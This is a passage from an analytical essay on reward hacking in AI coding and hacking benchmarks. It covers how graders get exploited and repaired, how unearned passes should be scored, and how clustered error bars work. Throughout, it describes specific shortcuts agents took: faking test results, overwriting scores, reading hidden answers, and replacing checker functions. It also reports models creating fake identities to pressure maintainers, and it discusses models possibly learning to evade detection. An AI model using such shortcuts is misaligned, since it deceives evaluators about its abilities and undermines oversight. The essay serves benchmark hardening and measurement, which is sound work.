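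The second is the effective number of mechanisms, 1/Σ*p*², which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each mechanism's share (*p*) of the unearned passes. The shares here are 24/30, 4/30 and 2/30, so the sum of the squares is about 0.66 and the effective number is about 1.5. Three equally common mechanisms would give 3. Ecologists use the same formula to measure species diversity.

Both numbers depend on how the evaluator groups the passes:

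| Grouping of the same 30 passes | Groups | Largest share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| By repair (24, 4 and 2) | 3 | 80% | 1.5 |
| Two versions of the main shortcut counted separately (12, 12, 4 and 2) | 4 | 40% | 2.9 |
| Every use of the main shortcut counted separately | 26 | 13% | 20.5 |
| Everything labeled "cheating" | 1 | 100% | 1 |

If a grader counts one flaw as many small problems, someone might repair tasks one by one when a single change to the harness would do. Grouping several flaws under one cause can make one repair seem sufficient when it would leave the other flaws open.

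A few unexplained passes matter much less when one mechanism dominates. Suppose the evaluator has confirmed the cause of the 24 passes but can't explain the other six. The effective number is 1.47 if those six share one mechanism and 1.55 if each has its own.

The cxxfilt crashes show why the effective number is useful alongside a simple count. The team traced crashes to nine bugs. One bug caused about 55% of these crashes and two others caused most of the rest, so the effective number is only about 2.6. The simple count still matters because the six rarer bugs also needed fixing, and a rare mechanism in a benchmark may become common when a new model starts using it.

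Neither number measures how much an agent cheated, so evaluators should also report the total number of unearned passes. The effective number would be 30 for an agent that special-cased the tests on 30 tasks, if each task needed its own repair, and 1 for an agent with a single unearned pass.

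## Can the flaw be repaired before it is used?

Benchmark builders can address flaws before an agent exploits them. They can design the benchmark so that the agent can't reach the grader, or have one model attack the grader while another repairs it. Separating the agent from the grader stops most shortcuts that depend on a shared flaw. It helps much less with weak tests, and repairing those can make a grader reject honest work.

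### Grading in a container the agent never touched

SWE-bench Pro originally graded each patch in the container where the agent had just worked. The harness restored the test files before grading, but not the installed programs. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem with a scripted agent that gets full marks without changing any source code, by replacing Python with a script that prints "PASSED". Some real agents used the same gap when they couldn't download a fix. They altered the stored copies of software libraries or supplied an invented version, and neither change appeared in their patches.

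The revised benchmark saves the agent's changes as a patch, applies the patch to a new copy of the container and runs the tests there, so the fake Python and the altered libraries stay in the old container.

A new container doesn't help if the shortcut is in the patch. SWE-bench already applied patches in fresh containers, but the file that rewrote its test results was part of the patch. Builders therefore also have to limit what they copy from the agent's container to the grader's. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* describes a Terminal-Bench task in which an agent has to correct a calculation in Astropy. One repair moved the tests to a new container but copied over the whole project folder, so an agent could still replace the real tests with its own. The next repair copied only the file that needed fixing.

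That wasn't enough either, because a grader has to run the agent's code to test it. The tests used a function to compare results, and the attacking agent's code replaced it with one that did nothing. After the researchers' repair model wrote a separate comparison function, the attacker overwrote that one too.

Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, assumed from the start that the agent's code might be hostile. In each of their 69 tasks, an agent extends one project over 5 to 15 steps. After every step, a separate container rebuilds the program from its source code and runs it under an account that can't read the expected outputs or write the score. The team attacked early versions of its own graders and found shortcuts that still worked, including these:

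| Task | Shortcut | Result | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| File server | A background process overwrites the score | Step passed | Send the score through a channel the agent can't write to |
| Go programming tools | A program reads the expected outputs | 62 of 133 cases passed | Make those files unreadable to the agent's code |
| Protocol Buffers, a data format | The agent hides the official program in a compressed file | Step passed | Search for copied code, even in compressed files |
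| BoringSSL, an encryption library | A cache returns stored results for repeated inputs | 194-fold speedup (reference solution: 38-fold) | Change the input on every timed run |

The cache would have worked in any container, since the flaw was that the grader reused its inputs.

### A repair for each class of flaw

Wang and colleagues turned their eight classes of flaw into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark builders. They also advise reviewers to go through everything the grader reads and ask "what if the agent controlled this?" The table gives one repair for each class.

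| Class of flaw | Repair | Shortcut it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | Run the grader outside the agent's container | Replacing the download program on Terminal-Bench |
| Untrusted output | Make scoring programs read-only and check them before use | Overwriting the log parser on SWE-bench Pro |
| Answers within reach | Keep answers out of the agent's file system | Opening WebArena's settings files |
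| Running the agent's text as code | Accept only data in a fixed format | Replacing AgentBench's comparison routine |
| Instructions to a judge | Mark where the agent's text begins and ends | Addressing the judge in a WebArena answer |
| Loose matching | Require near-exact matches for short answers | Listing every number from 0 to 999 |
| Gaps in scoring logic | Run an agent that does nothing and investigate any pass | Sending any reply on FieldWorkArena |
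| Excessive permissions | Allow only what the task needs | Taking over the computer that runs AgentBench |

An agent that used the last shortcut to run its own code in AgentBench's database grader could have raised its score and also taken control of the whole host computer. The grader had administrator rights and could control the host's container software, although it needed neither to compare answers.

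Isolation can't hide answers that are already public. NetArena's builders published 5,000 questions with their answers in the benchmark's code repository. For such tasks, builders have to restrict internet access or write new questions. On SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, the model passed only 237 of those tasks. In the revised benchmark, the agent can contact only the server that runs its model.

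### Did BenchJack's repairs hold?

After the audit, Wang and colleagues had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. The original exploits then passed almost no tasks. But BenchJack found new exploits when the team ran it again on the repaired versions, and only four of the repairs had cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly vulnerable.

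The team blames the benchmarks' designs, calling such flaws "not bugs to be patched, but design choices to be undone". If an agent and a grader run in the same process, blocking one way for the agent to interfere with the grader leaves many others.

The four benchmarks that held up best were AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After three rounds of attack and repair, BenchJack could exploit fewer than 10% of the tasks on each, and none on WebArena or OSWorld.

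These results support the case for isolation, but less clearly than the paper suggests. The team chose the four benchmarks because they had done well in the first round. It describes them as free of major design flaws, although its own audit lists isolation failure as a major flaw of SWE-bench Pro. A rate of 0% means only that BenchJack, the tool that guided the repairs, found nothing more. The published rates also don't show whether the repaired graders still accepted honest solutions.

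### A hacker, a fixer and a solver

Zhong and colleagues include a check for that in their "hacker-fixer loop", which gives three roles to language models:

1. The hacker tries to pass a task without solving it. It gets up to three attempts and can read the grader's code.
2. The fixer studies a successful attack and changes the grader to block it.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly. If it fails, the loop undoes the change and shows the fixer what went wrong.

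The loop normally stops after ten rounds, or earlier if the hacker fails all three attempts. The hacker is a weaker model than future attackers, so it is allowed to read the grader to compensate.

Many tasks share grading code, so fixers working separately would keep writing the same repair. On KernelBench, for instance, 100 fixers would each have to block the fake timer. Zhong and colleagues therefore set up a shared pool of repairs. When a fixer improves the shared code, it publishes the change, and the fixers on other tasks add it to their own copies.

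When tasks share a harness, as they do on KernelBench, one repair can protect all of them. KernelBench's 45 tasks contributed 171 changes to the pool. The final grader for the first task, matrix multiplication, contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none of its own. Some of these repairs ran the reference program and the submitted kernel in separate processes, and another made the random seeds unpredictable.

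Both additions helped. With neither the pool nor access to the grader's code, the hacker gave up after two rounds, and 52% of known attacks still worked.

### Why did KernelBench reach 0% when Terminal-Bench did not?

Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash and tested the repaired graders against a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one test they described publicly known exploits to the attacker, and in the other the attacker had to find its own.

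| Attacks that succeeded | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, known exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, no hints | 76% | 0% |
| Terminal-Bench, known exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal-Bench, no hints | 39% | 17% |

Because KernelBench uses a shared grader, the team measured the result on a single task. The Terminal-Bench figures cover 77 tasks with different tests and environments. Zhong and colleagues also point out that people had devised the known exploits, and that some required ideas the hacker never produced.

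A more important reason is probably that all eight known Terminal-Bench exploits interfere with programs or other parts of the environment that the grader uses. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* tested exploits from the same two sources with Claude Opus 5 as the attacker. Moving the grader to its own container reduced the attack success rate from 95.4% to 18.3% before any other repair, whereas after 15 rounds of repairs without moving it, 82.0% of attacks still succeeded.

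The 0% on KernelBench came from attacks that couldn't adapt to the repairs, because Zhong and colleagues generated the attacks once and submitted the same kernels to each version of the grader. In the later paper, Opus 5 wrote new attacks on 53 repaired KernelBench tasks. It never succeeded without seeing the grader's code, but 81.1% of its attempts worked when it could read the code.

### Can a weaker model protect a grader from a stronger one?

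The later method starts by separating the agent from the grader. It runs the reference solution, notes which files change and copies only the relevant files to a new container. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, then attacks and repairs the grader for up to 15 rounds. The table shows Opus 5's results on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. The figures are shares of attempts, so they are lower than the shares of tasks with at least one successful attack.

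| Opus 5's attempts that passed | Original | Separate container | After the repair loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to cheat | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Told to cheat and given known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Told to cheat and able to read the grader | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Solving the task honestly | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

So a weaker model can make a grader much harder for a stronger one to cheat. In the first row, about 40 of the 58 points gained come from the separate container, and the other 18 come from the loop.

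But separation made almost no difference to an attacker that could read the tests (third row), because it could look for wrong answers that the tests would accept. Even after all the repairs, Opus 5 cheated successfully on 71.6% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. Many benchmarks publish their grading code, so builders can't assume that an agent has never seen it.

Results were also weaker on SETA's automatically generated tasks, where Opus 5's success rate without hints fell from 90.1% to 35.1%.

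One KernelBench task, in which the kernel has to average a large set of numbers, shows why the loop needs several rounds. The hacker first overwrote the reference results with zeros and submitted zeros. After the fixer blocked that, the hacker read the saved reference results, and later it altered the reference program. It then returned correct results when the grader was checking them and zeros when it was timing the kernel. When the fixer had the grader check the timed runs too, the hacker calculated the right answer once and reused it. The fifth repair supplied new input for every run, and the next three attacks failed.

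The researchers also tried collecting up to 15 attacks in advance and making one repair. This cost about $0.24 per Terminal-Bench task, compared with $1.45 for the full loop. But with the same checks on honest solutions, 83.3% of attacks by a model that could read the grader still worked, compared with 63.1% after the full loop.

### Repairs that reject honest work

On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues ended up with a grader that stopped every attack but also rejected every honest solution. To save time, they had used the fixed reference solution as the solver instead of a model. The reference solution never used load_inline, a standard function for adding custom GPU code, although the task instructions showed agents how to use it. The reference solution therefore still passed when the fixers blocked the function along with the exploits.

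At one point a fixer noticed the problem and corrected it, which raised the pass rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest solutions to 94%. Then the task imported the faulty repair from the shared pool again, and the rate fell back to zero. The team later had the fixer relax two of the defenses, after which 98% of Gemini's honest solutions passed and all the attacks still failed. The 0% attack rate in the team's main results comes from this relaxed version.

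On Terminal-Bench, a model did act as the solver, but the share of honest attempts that passed still fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task, where the agent has to debug a statistical model, the fixer added a test that compared the agent's calculations with a reference. The test stopped agents from faking success but also rejected reasonable changes to the method.

The later paper uses stricter checks. A reviewer looks for repairs that change what the task requires, the new grader has to accept a collection of known honest solutions, and a model that has seen none of those solutions has to solve the task. Opus 5's honest success rate was 91.2% with these checks and 71.2% without them. The fresh attempt matters because old solutions don't cover every valid approach. In one task, a repaired grader accepted all 11 saved solutions but failed a new one, because the grader no longer copied a file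 that the new solution needed.

Some tasks cannot be fixed by changing their tests. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. A test running inside the container cannot distinguish the result from an ordinary deletion.

### What 404 hours of engineering achieved

The automated repairs cost a few dollars per task at most, but people still need to check that the tasks are fair. After auditing SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark.

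For the revised version, Dan and colleagues used two language-model audits to flag 200 of the 731 tasks. Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours on the flagged tasks, about two hours each. When an engineer rewrote a task's instructions, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original had to solve the task from the new text. The team kept the change only if that solution passed the hidden tests. The team made specific repairs to 391 tasks and removed 89, leaving 642.

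Much of this work dealt with legitimate solutions that the grader had wrongly failed. Shared code can also cause many of these errors at once. The program that ran the Python tests sometimes started up to 128 processes for a small file and crashed, so the team changed the process setting on more than 300 tasks.

The engineers did little to strengthen weak tests, because the project's rules prohibited writing new ones. Of the tasks whose tests missed part of the work, they removed 33 and repaired only one. This may help explain why Rajan could still find exploits in the revised benchmark. The new harness protects the tests from tampering but doesn't make them more thorough.

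### Comparing scores before and after a repair

Repairing a benchmark changes the test, so scores from before and after the repair are not directly comparable. Closing shortcuts usually lowers scores, while correcting unfair tests raises them, and many revisions make both kinds of change.

Terminal-Bench 2.1, released in May 2026, repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, mostly to correct unfair failures. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), some tasks relied on outside software that had since changed, some allowed too little time or computing power, and some had instructions that didn't match their tests. One task's instructions specified a PostgreSQL query, but its tests checked for Spark SQL.

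In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re compared 19 agents on the original and repaired versions. Scores rose by up to 12 points after the repairs, but the ranking hardly changed. The rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 would mean the same order. Changing the scaffold around an OpenAI model made a larger difference than the repairs, lowering its score by up to 29.9 points.

The stable ranking is good news for people who compare agents, but it doesn't show that rankings would stay the same if shortcuts were removed. Unfair failures may affect most agents about equally, whereas agents differ greatly in how often they cheat. Cursor's stricter harness changed the order of the models.

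Terminal-Bench's version numbers now indicate what to do with old results. If the first number changes, people must rerun the agents, because the tasks or the agents' environment changed. If the second changes, they can regrade saved work, and if the third changes, they can keep the old scores.

The maintainers put removing reward hacks in the second group. That works when the flaw is in the grader, but if agents copied the answers, people need to rerun the agents.

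## How should a score count passes that share one shortcut?

In the 100-task example, the agent earned 40 passes, got 30 more through three shortcuts and failed the other 30 tasks. An evaluator who wants to publish one percentage has to decide how to count the 30 shortcut passes, and the score can be anywhere from 40% to 70% depending on the rule.

### Five rules for the same hundred tasks

Let *N* be the number of tasks, *E* the earned passes, *U* the unearned passes and *M* the number of mechanisms behind the unearned ones. Suppose the evaluator fixes the flaws and reruns the agent on the *U* tasks, and the agent solves *R* of them. In the example, *N* = 100, *E* = 40, *U* = 30 and *M* = 3, and *R* might be 9.

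| Rule | Formula | Score | Honest passes it assumes among the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the raw score | (*E* + *U*)/*N* | 70% | 30 |
| Mark unearned passes as failures | *E*/*N* | 40% | 0 |
| Drop the affected tasks | *E*/(*N* − *U*) | 57% | About 17 |
| Count each mechanism once | (*E* + *M*)/*N* | 43% | 3 |
| Close the flaws and run the tasks again | (*E* + *R*)/*N* | 49% | 9, observed |

Each of the first four rules amounts to a guess about how many of the 30 tasks the agent would have solved without a shortcut, and only the last rule involves checking that number.

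Dropping the 30 affected tasks gives a score of 40/70, which assumes the agent would have solved them at the same rate as the other 70. But the 30 aren't a random sample, because the agent's own behavior selected them, and agents tend to cheat more when they can't succeed honestly. At the extreme, an agent that successfully uses a shortcut whenever it gets stuck scores 100% after the affected tasks are dropped, whether it solved 90 tasks honestly or only five. Different agents also lose different tasks under this rule, so their scores are no longer based on the same test.

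Counting each mechanism once reflects the fact that the agent made only three discoveries, but the resulting 43% is not a success rate, because a mechanism isn't a task. The rule also gives a higher score to an agent that uses more shortcuts. An agent that passed the same 30 tasks with ten different shortcuts would score 50%. The score also depends on how the evaluator groups the passes. The four groupings of these 30 passes in the discussion of concentration had 3, 4, 26 and 1 groups, which would give scores of 43%, 44%, 66% and 41%.

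The last rule requires new runs. If the evaluator only regraded the saved submissions with a repaired grader, the 26 passes from the two grading flaws would become failures, but the four copied answers would still pass because they are correct. The score would be 44%.

### What would the agent have done without the shortcut?

An agent that gets an unearned pass might still have been able to solve the task without the shortcut. It may have taken the shortcut because that was quicker, or because it came across the answer before trying anything else. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, passed about as many of Dreadnode's hacking challenges when the instructions forbade cheating as when they did not mention it.

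The honest result on such a task is simply missing. The audited score fills every gap with a failure and the raw score fills every gap with a success, so the agent's honest score *s* lies somewhere between them:

*E*/*N* ≤ *s* ≤ (*E* + *U*)/*N*

In the example, the range is 40% to 70%. Its width is *U*/*N*, the share of tasks with an unearned pass. Narrowing it using the same data requires an assumption about what the agent would have done without the shortcut.

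The range also depends on the audit. If the reviewer missed some shortcuts, the lower end should be below 40%. If some of the agent's failed attempts were shortcuts that didn't work, the upper end should be higher, because the agent might have solved those tasks without a shortcut. Five such attempts would raise the upper end to 75%.

A rerun replaces the guess with a result, but rerunning only the 30 affected tasks can inflate the agent's score. Suppose the agent solves a certain kind of task half the time and uses a shortcut only after a legitimate attempt fails. In the first run, it solves half of these tasks without the shortcut. The rerun gives it a second try at the other half, and it solves half of those, so it scores 75% on tasks it solves only 50% of the time. Rerunning all 100 tasks and using only the new results avoids this problem, but someone still has to audit the new passes.

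### What an evaluator should publish

A useful report would include the raw score, the audited score, a table of unearned passes by mechanism, and the result of a rerun with the flaws closed. For the example, the table could look like this, with invented figures for the tasks exposed and the reruns:

| Mechanism | Repair | Tasks exposed | Unearned passes | Solved in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
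| Flaw in how the harness collects results | Collect them outside the agent's container | 100 | 24 | 7 |
| Answers in a shared folder | Remove the folder | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Comparison routine that accepts any output | Replace the routine | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Readers who disagree with a decision can use this table to recalculate the score. For example, someone who thinks reading a file in an open folder is fair can add the four passes back and get an audited score of 44%.

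An evaluator who can report only one number should report the rerun score. Without a rerun, the evaluator should give the range. The midpoint, 55%, is no better supported than any other value in the range, because it assumes that the agent would have solved exactly half of the affected tasks.

The report should also state what the agent was allowed to do. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation gave no clear preferred setup, so CAISI's staff discovered the difference by reading other people's transcripts. CAISI now runs coding evaluations fully offline. In hacking evaluations, it lets agents install software and visit an approved list of sites.

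Evaluators who can't review every pass can compare two scores instead. *SpecBench* (2026) has agents build large programs from a specification. The tests an agent can see check one feature at a time, such as a single type of database query, and a hidden set checks the same features in combination. *SpecBench* calls the difference between the two scores the "reward hacking gap". This method needs no judge, but the gap can also include honest mistakes in how the features work together, and it doesn't show whether many passes share a cause.

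### When one shortcut should count once

Counting each mechanism once is right when someone wants to know how many flaws need repair or to list the different ways a model misbehaves. A developer might use such a list to decide what safeguards to build.

It is wrong for measuring how often a model misbehaves. CyberScoop, a security news site, reports that in a hacking evaluation by AISI, two models took a total of 19 malicious actions beyond the test in 10 of 122 runs. For example, they tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake online identities to press its maintainers to approve it.

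Counting the runs in which something went wrong gives a rate of about 8%. The number of harmful actions is more useful for cleaning up, and the number of distinct kinds of action is more useful for prevention. If an evaluator reported only the number of kinds, a model that took the same harmful action in every run would look safer than one that took two different harmful actions once each.

A rate of misbehavior is easier to interpret when it accounts for how many chances the agent had. In the example, the agent exploited the flaw in result collection on 24 of the 100 tasks where it could have, but it used the answer folder on four of five. The raw counts, 24 and 4, suggest that it was more inclined to exploit the flaw. The agent may be more willing to read an answer than to falsify a test result, or the folder may have been easier to notice.

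### How METR scores reward hacking

METR normally marks a run as a failure if the model cheats. It defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR applies this rule. METR runs each model six times on every task, about 1,000 runs in all. Staff, language models and keyword searches flag runs that may involve reward hacking, and several people then review the flagged runs and decide which scores to change.

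METR reports a time horizon rather than the share of tasks passed. It fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from how long a task takes a human expert, then finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. The result can depend heavily on a few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original set had only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours, the range in which leading models were improving in 2025. METR has since enlarged the set.

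This sensitivity explains why the scoring rule mattered so much for GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting its cheating attempts as successes instead of failures raised its time horizon from about 11 hours to more than 270. In the 100-task example, by contrast, the raw score is only 1.75 times the audited one. When a model appears to pass most of the longest tasks, the curve falls to 50% only at lengths where METR has few or no tasks. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable, and even the 11-hour estimate has a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.

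Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated made the estimate too uncertain to be useful because, METR explains, it left no data for several informative long tasks. This is the weakness of the dropping rule in a real evaluation, since the cheating removed the tasks that would have shown how far the model's ability extended.

The rule also changes how the model ranks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, a time horizon of 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would have been far ahead of both.

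METR turned to benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that Sol was not significantly better than the leading models at software and research tasks. Sol may have used shortcuts on those benchmarks too, but shortcuts would tend to raise its scores, so they are unlikely to have hidden a large advance.

In a November evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR relied mainly on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic. Reviewers can study the runs on a single task closely, but one overlooked shortcut could undermine much of the evidence. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in METR's latest capability report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities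 most relevant to AI research were also "getting harder to measure".

### Other evaluators and the companies' own reports

Terminal-Bench follows the same basic rule as METR. Its maintainers plan to publish the judge that checks passing attempts, so that people can test their entries before submitting them. This should help honest submitters catch problems, but it would also let someone adjust an agent until the judge no longer flagged its attempts.

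NIST recommends different rules for rare and common cheating. When cheating is rare, evaluators may be able to find the affected samples and discard them. When it affects many tasks, they might instead have the grader automatically mark those samples as failures. This is sensible because the choice hardly matters when cheating is rare. If 100 samples include 40 earned passes and one unearned pass, discarding the unearned pass gives a score of 40.4%, and marking it as a failure gives 40%. With 30 unearned passes, the scores are 57% and 40%.

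Kouremetis and colleagues write that system cards, the reports AI companies publish with new models, give pass rates that include cheated passes. They cite Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, which called Cybench "saturated" after pass rates of nearly 100%, without an audit for cheating. The label may still have been fair, given how many challenges the later Opus 4.8 solved cleanly under stricter instructions, but readers of the card couldn't tell without an audit.

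Companies may also test for shortcuts separately. OpenAI built a version of ExploitGym to measure how often a model goes beyond its assigned scope when a task is difficult or impossible. According to noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's results were 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards and 0.0% for GPT-6 Astra. A separate result like this helps compare how models behave, but it doesn't correct the capability scores published beside it. To correct those, a reader would need to know how many passes on each benchmark came from the same behavior.

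A rate of zero could also mean either that the model has stopped taking shortcuts or that it has become better at recognizing tests or hiding what it does. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cheating was fairly easy to see, METR wrote that it might worry more if later models showed far fewer such tendencies, because they could have learned to evade detection. The same concern applies to audited scores, which are too high if reviewers miss well-hidden shortcuts.

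### Does finding a shortcut count as a capability?

People who test dangerous skills have a reason to object to marking every shortcut as a failure. A real attacker doesn't care whether the test designer intended a method. If an agent breaks into a system by an unexpected route and the evaluator records a failure, the score could make a dangerous model look safe.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test that avoids the problem by having no intended route. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practicing attacks. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, using attack paths that AISI had not intentionally placed there, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Astra models' routes count in full because the task was to find a way in.

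Evaluators sometimes relax other restrictions for the same reason. OpenAI reports that AISI left internet access on in some cyber-range tests so that agents could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. NIST accepts that full internet access can be the most realistic way to measure the upper limit of a model's capabilities.

Some shortcuts also take skill. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a program that solves contest problems. The model replaced the function that checked solutions with one that always reported success. The first replacement failed because the scoring script needed a function it could await. o3 worked out the cause and rewrote the replacement, after which even a trivial program would get a perfect accuracy of 1.0. This was competent debugging, and a score of zero would not reflect it. But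 it is weak evidence that o3 could solve the contest problems, which the score was meant to measure.

CAISI's new instructions for CVE-Bench give credit only for the skill the test is meant to measure. They tell agents that causing the right outcome without exploiting the specified security hole "will be judged a failure", which rules out methods like GPT-4o's flood of random data. This rule makes sense if the evaluator wants to know whether a model can exploit a particular weakness, but the flood is a success if the question is whether the model could take a server offline.

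The instructions also forbid agents to look up exploit code or detailed analyses of the hole. A real attacker could use both, so a score under this rule may understate the practical danger, but it better indicates how the model would handle a newly discovered hole that nobody has written about. CAISI lets agents download and study the target's source code, as human researchers often do, though its earlier rules seemed to prohibit this.

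The evaluator can settle much of the dispute by asking whether the same method would work on the real target. An unplanned route through a simulated network probably would, at least if the real network had similar defenses. Copying a flag from a competition walkthrough would not, because a real target has no published solution. Falsifying a test report wouldn't either, but if the agent had to escape from its container to do it, the escape is a hacking skill that could be dangerous elsewhere. The evaluator should report the escape separately and count it once, whether it produced one pass or 24.

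Which end of the range deserves more weight also depends on which error would do more harm. A company choosing a coding assistant is hurt more by an inflated score, so it should give more weight to the lower end. When a developer is deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards, a score that is too low is more dangerous, so the developer should look at the upper end. OpenAI has to make such decisions before each release. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, treats all three GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement.

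If the developer in the 100-task example had set its threshold at 30% or 80%, it would not need a rerun, because the whole range of 40% to 70% would fall on one side of the threshold. With a threshold of 60%, the raw score is above the threshold and the audited score is below it. The developer could then either apply the safeguards as a precaution or do the rerun.

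## How much evidence do many related passes give?

The range of 40% to 70% in the 100-task example reflects uncertainty about what the agent would have done without its shortcuts. Chance adds another uncertainty, because a different 100 tasks of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score. Evaluators show this second uncertainty with error bars, and the usual formula for them assumes that each task provides independent evidence.

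### What ordinary error bars assume

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary collection of similar tasks. The benchmark score then estimates the score the agent would get on the whole collection. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in that estimate. For independent tasks, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share of tasks passed and *n* is the number of tasks.

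If an agent passes half of 500 tasks, its pass rate has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 45.6% to 54.4%.

Dividing by *n* makes sense only if the result on one task doesn't help predict the result on another. Benchmark builders usually pick a few projects and take many tasks from each, or write several versions of one problem. An agent that knows Django well will tend to pass many Django tasks, and so will an agent that has found a flaw in the test program those tasks share. In both cases, the later passes partly repeat the evidence from the first.

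Repeated attempts at one task are related too. Miller therefore recommends averaging the attempts on each task and then calculating the standard error across tasks, rather than counting six attempts at each of 500 tasks as 3,000 separate results. Extra attempts reduce only the part of the error that comes from differences between the agent's attempts at the same task. In an example where task difficulty is spread evenly, going from one attempt to six reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by five-ninths. Unlimited attempts would reduce it by only two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of tasks.

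### Clustered errors and the design effect

The clustered standard error allows for related tasks by adding a term for each pair of tasks in the same group:

SE²(clustered) = SE²(ordinary) + (1/*n*²) × Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

Here *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the results on two different tasks in one group (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), *s̄* is the average result over all tasks, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. A pair increases the error if the agent passed both tasks or failed both, and decreases it if the agent passed only one. If results within groups are unrelated, these terms roughly cancel.

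When all groups are the same size, a simpler formula shows how much the grouping matters. The design effect is

*D* = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of tasks in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between two results from the same group. If *ρ* is 0, tasks from one group are no more alike than tasks from different groups. If it is 1, the agent always passes or fails a whole group together.

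The formula comes from the variance of a group's total. The *m* tasks contribute *m* times the variance of one task, and the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs each contribute *ρ* times that variance. The sum is *D* times the variance for *m* independent tasks. Correlation within groups therefore multiplies the standard error by √*D*. The benchmark's effective number of tasks is *n*/*D*, the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative.

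Suppose the 500 tasks come in 20 groups of 25 and *ρ* is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.2 = 5.8, so the effective number of tasks is about 86. The standard error rises from 2.2 to 5.4 points, and the confidence interval now runs from 39.4% to 60.6%. Other values of *ρ* give these results:

| Correlation within groups (*ρ*) | Design effect | Effective number of tasks | Standard error at a 50% score |
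|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 500 | 2.2 points |
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 227 | 3.3 points |
| 0.2 | 5.8 | 86 | 5.4 points |
| 0.5 | 13 | 38 | 8.1 points |
| 1 | 25 | 20 | 11.2 points |

Adding tasks to the same groups hardly helps. With *ρ* at 0.2, doubling every group to 50 tasks raises the effective number from 86 to 93, and even much larger groups could not raise it above 100. Adding 20 new groups of 25 instead would raise it to 172.

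Real benchmarks show effects of this size. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62, which implies a design effect of about 3.5 and a correlation of about 0.28. On RACE-H, another reading test, the increase was only about 10%, so evaluators have to measure the correlation rather than assume it. The threefold increase on DROP came from different questions about the same passage. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for calculating such errors, wrongly attributes it to repeated sampling of the same question.

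Two translations of one problem are more alike than two bugs in Django, so an honest agent's results on related tasks may be less correlated on a coding benchmark than on MGSM. A shortcut that works throughout some groups of tasks but not others would raise the correlation. The effective number of tasks can therefore differ between two agents tested on the same benchmark.

### A wider interval around the wrong score

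Accounting for clustering widens the interval but does not correct the bias from unearned passes. Suppose 75 of the 250 passes in the 500-task example came from a shared flaw, and the agent could not have solved any of those tasks honestly. Its true score would be 35%, below even the wider interval of 39.4% to 60.6%. The interval allows for errors in both directions, but unearned passes always raise the score. Adding more tasks with the same flaw would narrow the interval around the inflated score.

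The clustered formula fails when every task shares the flaw. In the 100-task example, the agent passed 70 tasks and the ordinary standard error is 4.6 points. If an evaluator puts all 100 tasks in one group because they use the same harness, the clustered formula gives about half a point, because the deviations from the average cancel out within the group. The formula can estimate how much results vary between groups only if there are several groups to compare, and this benchmark has only one harness.

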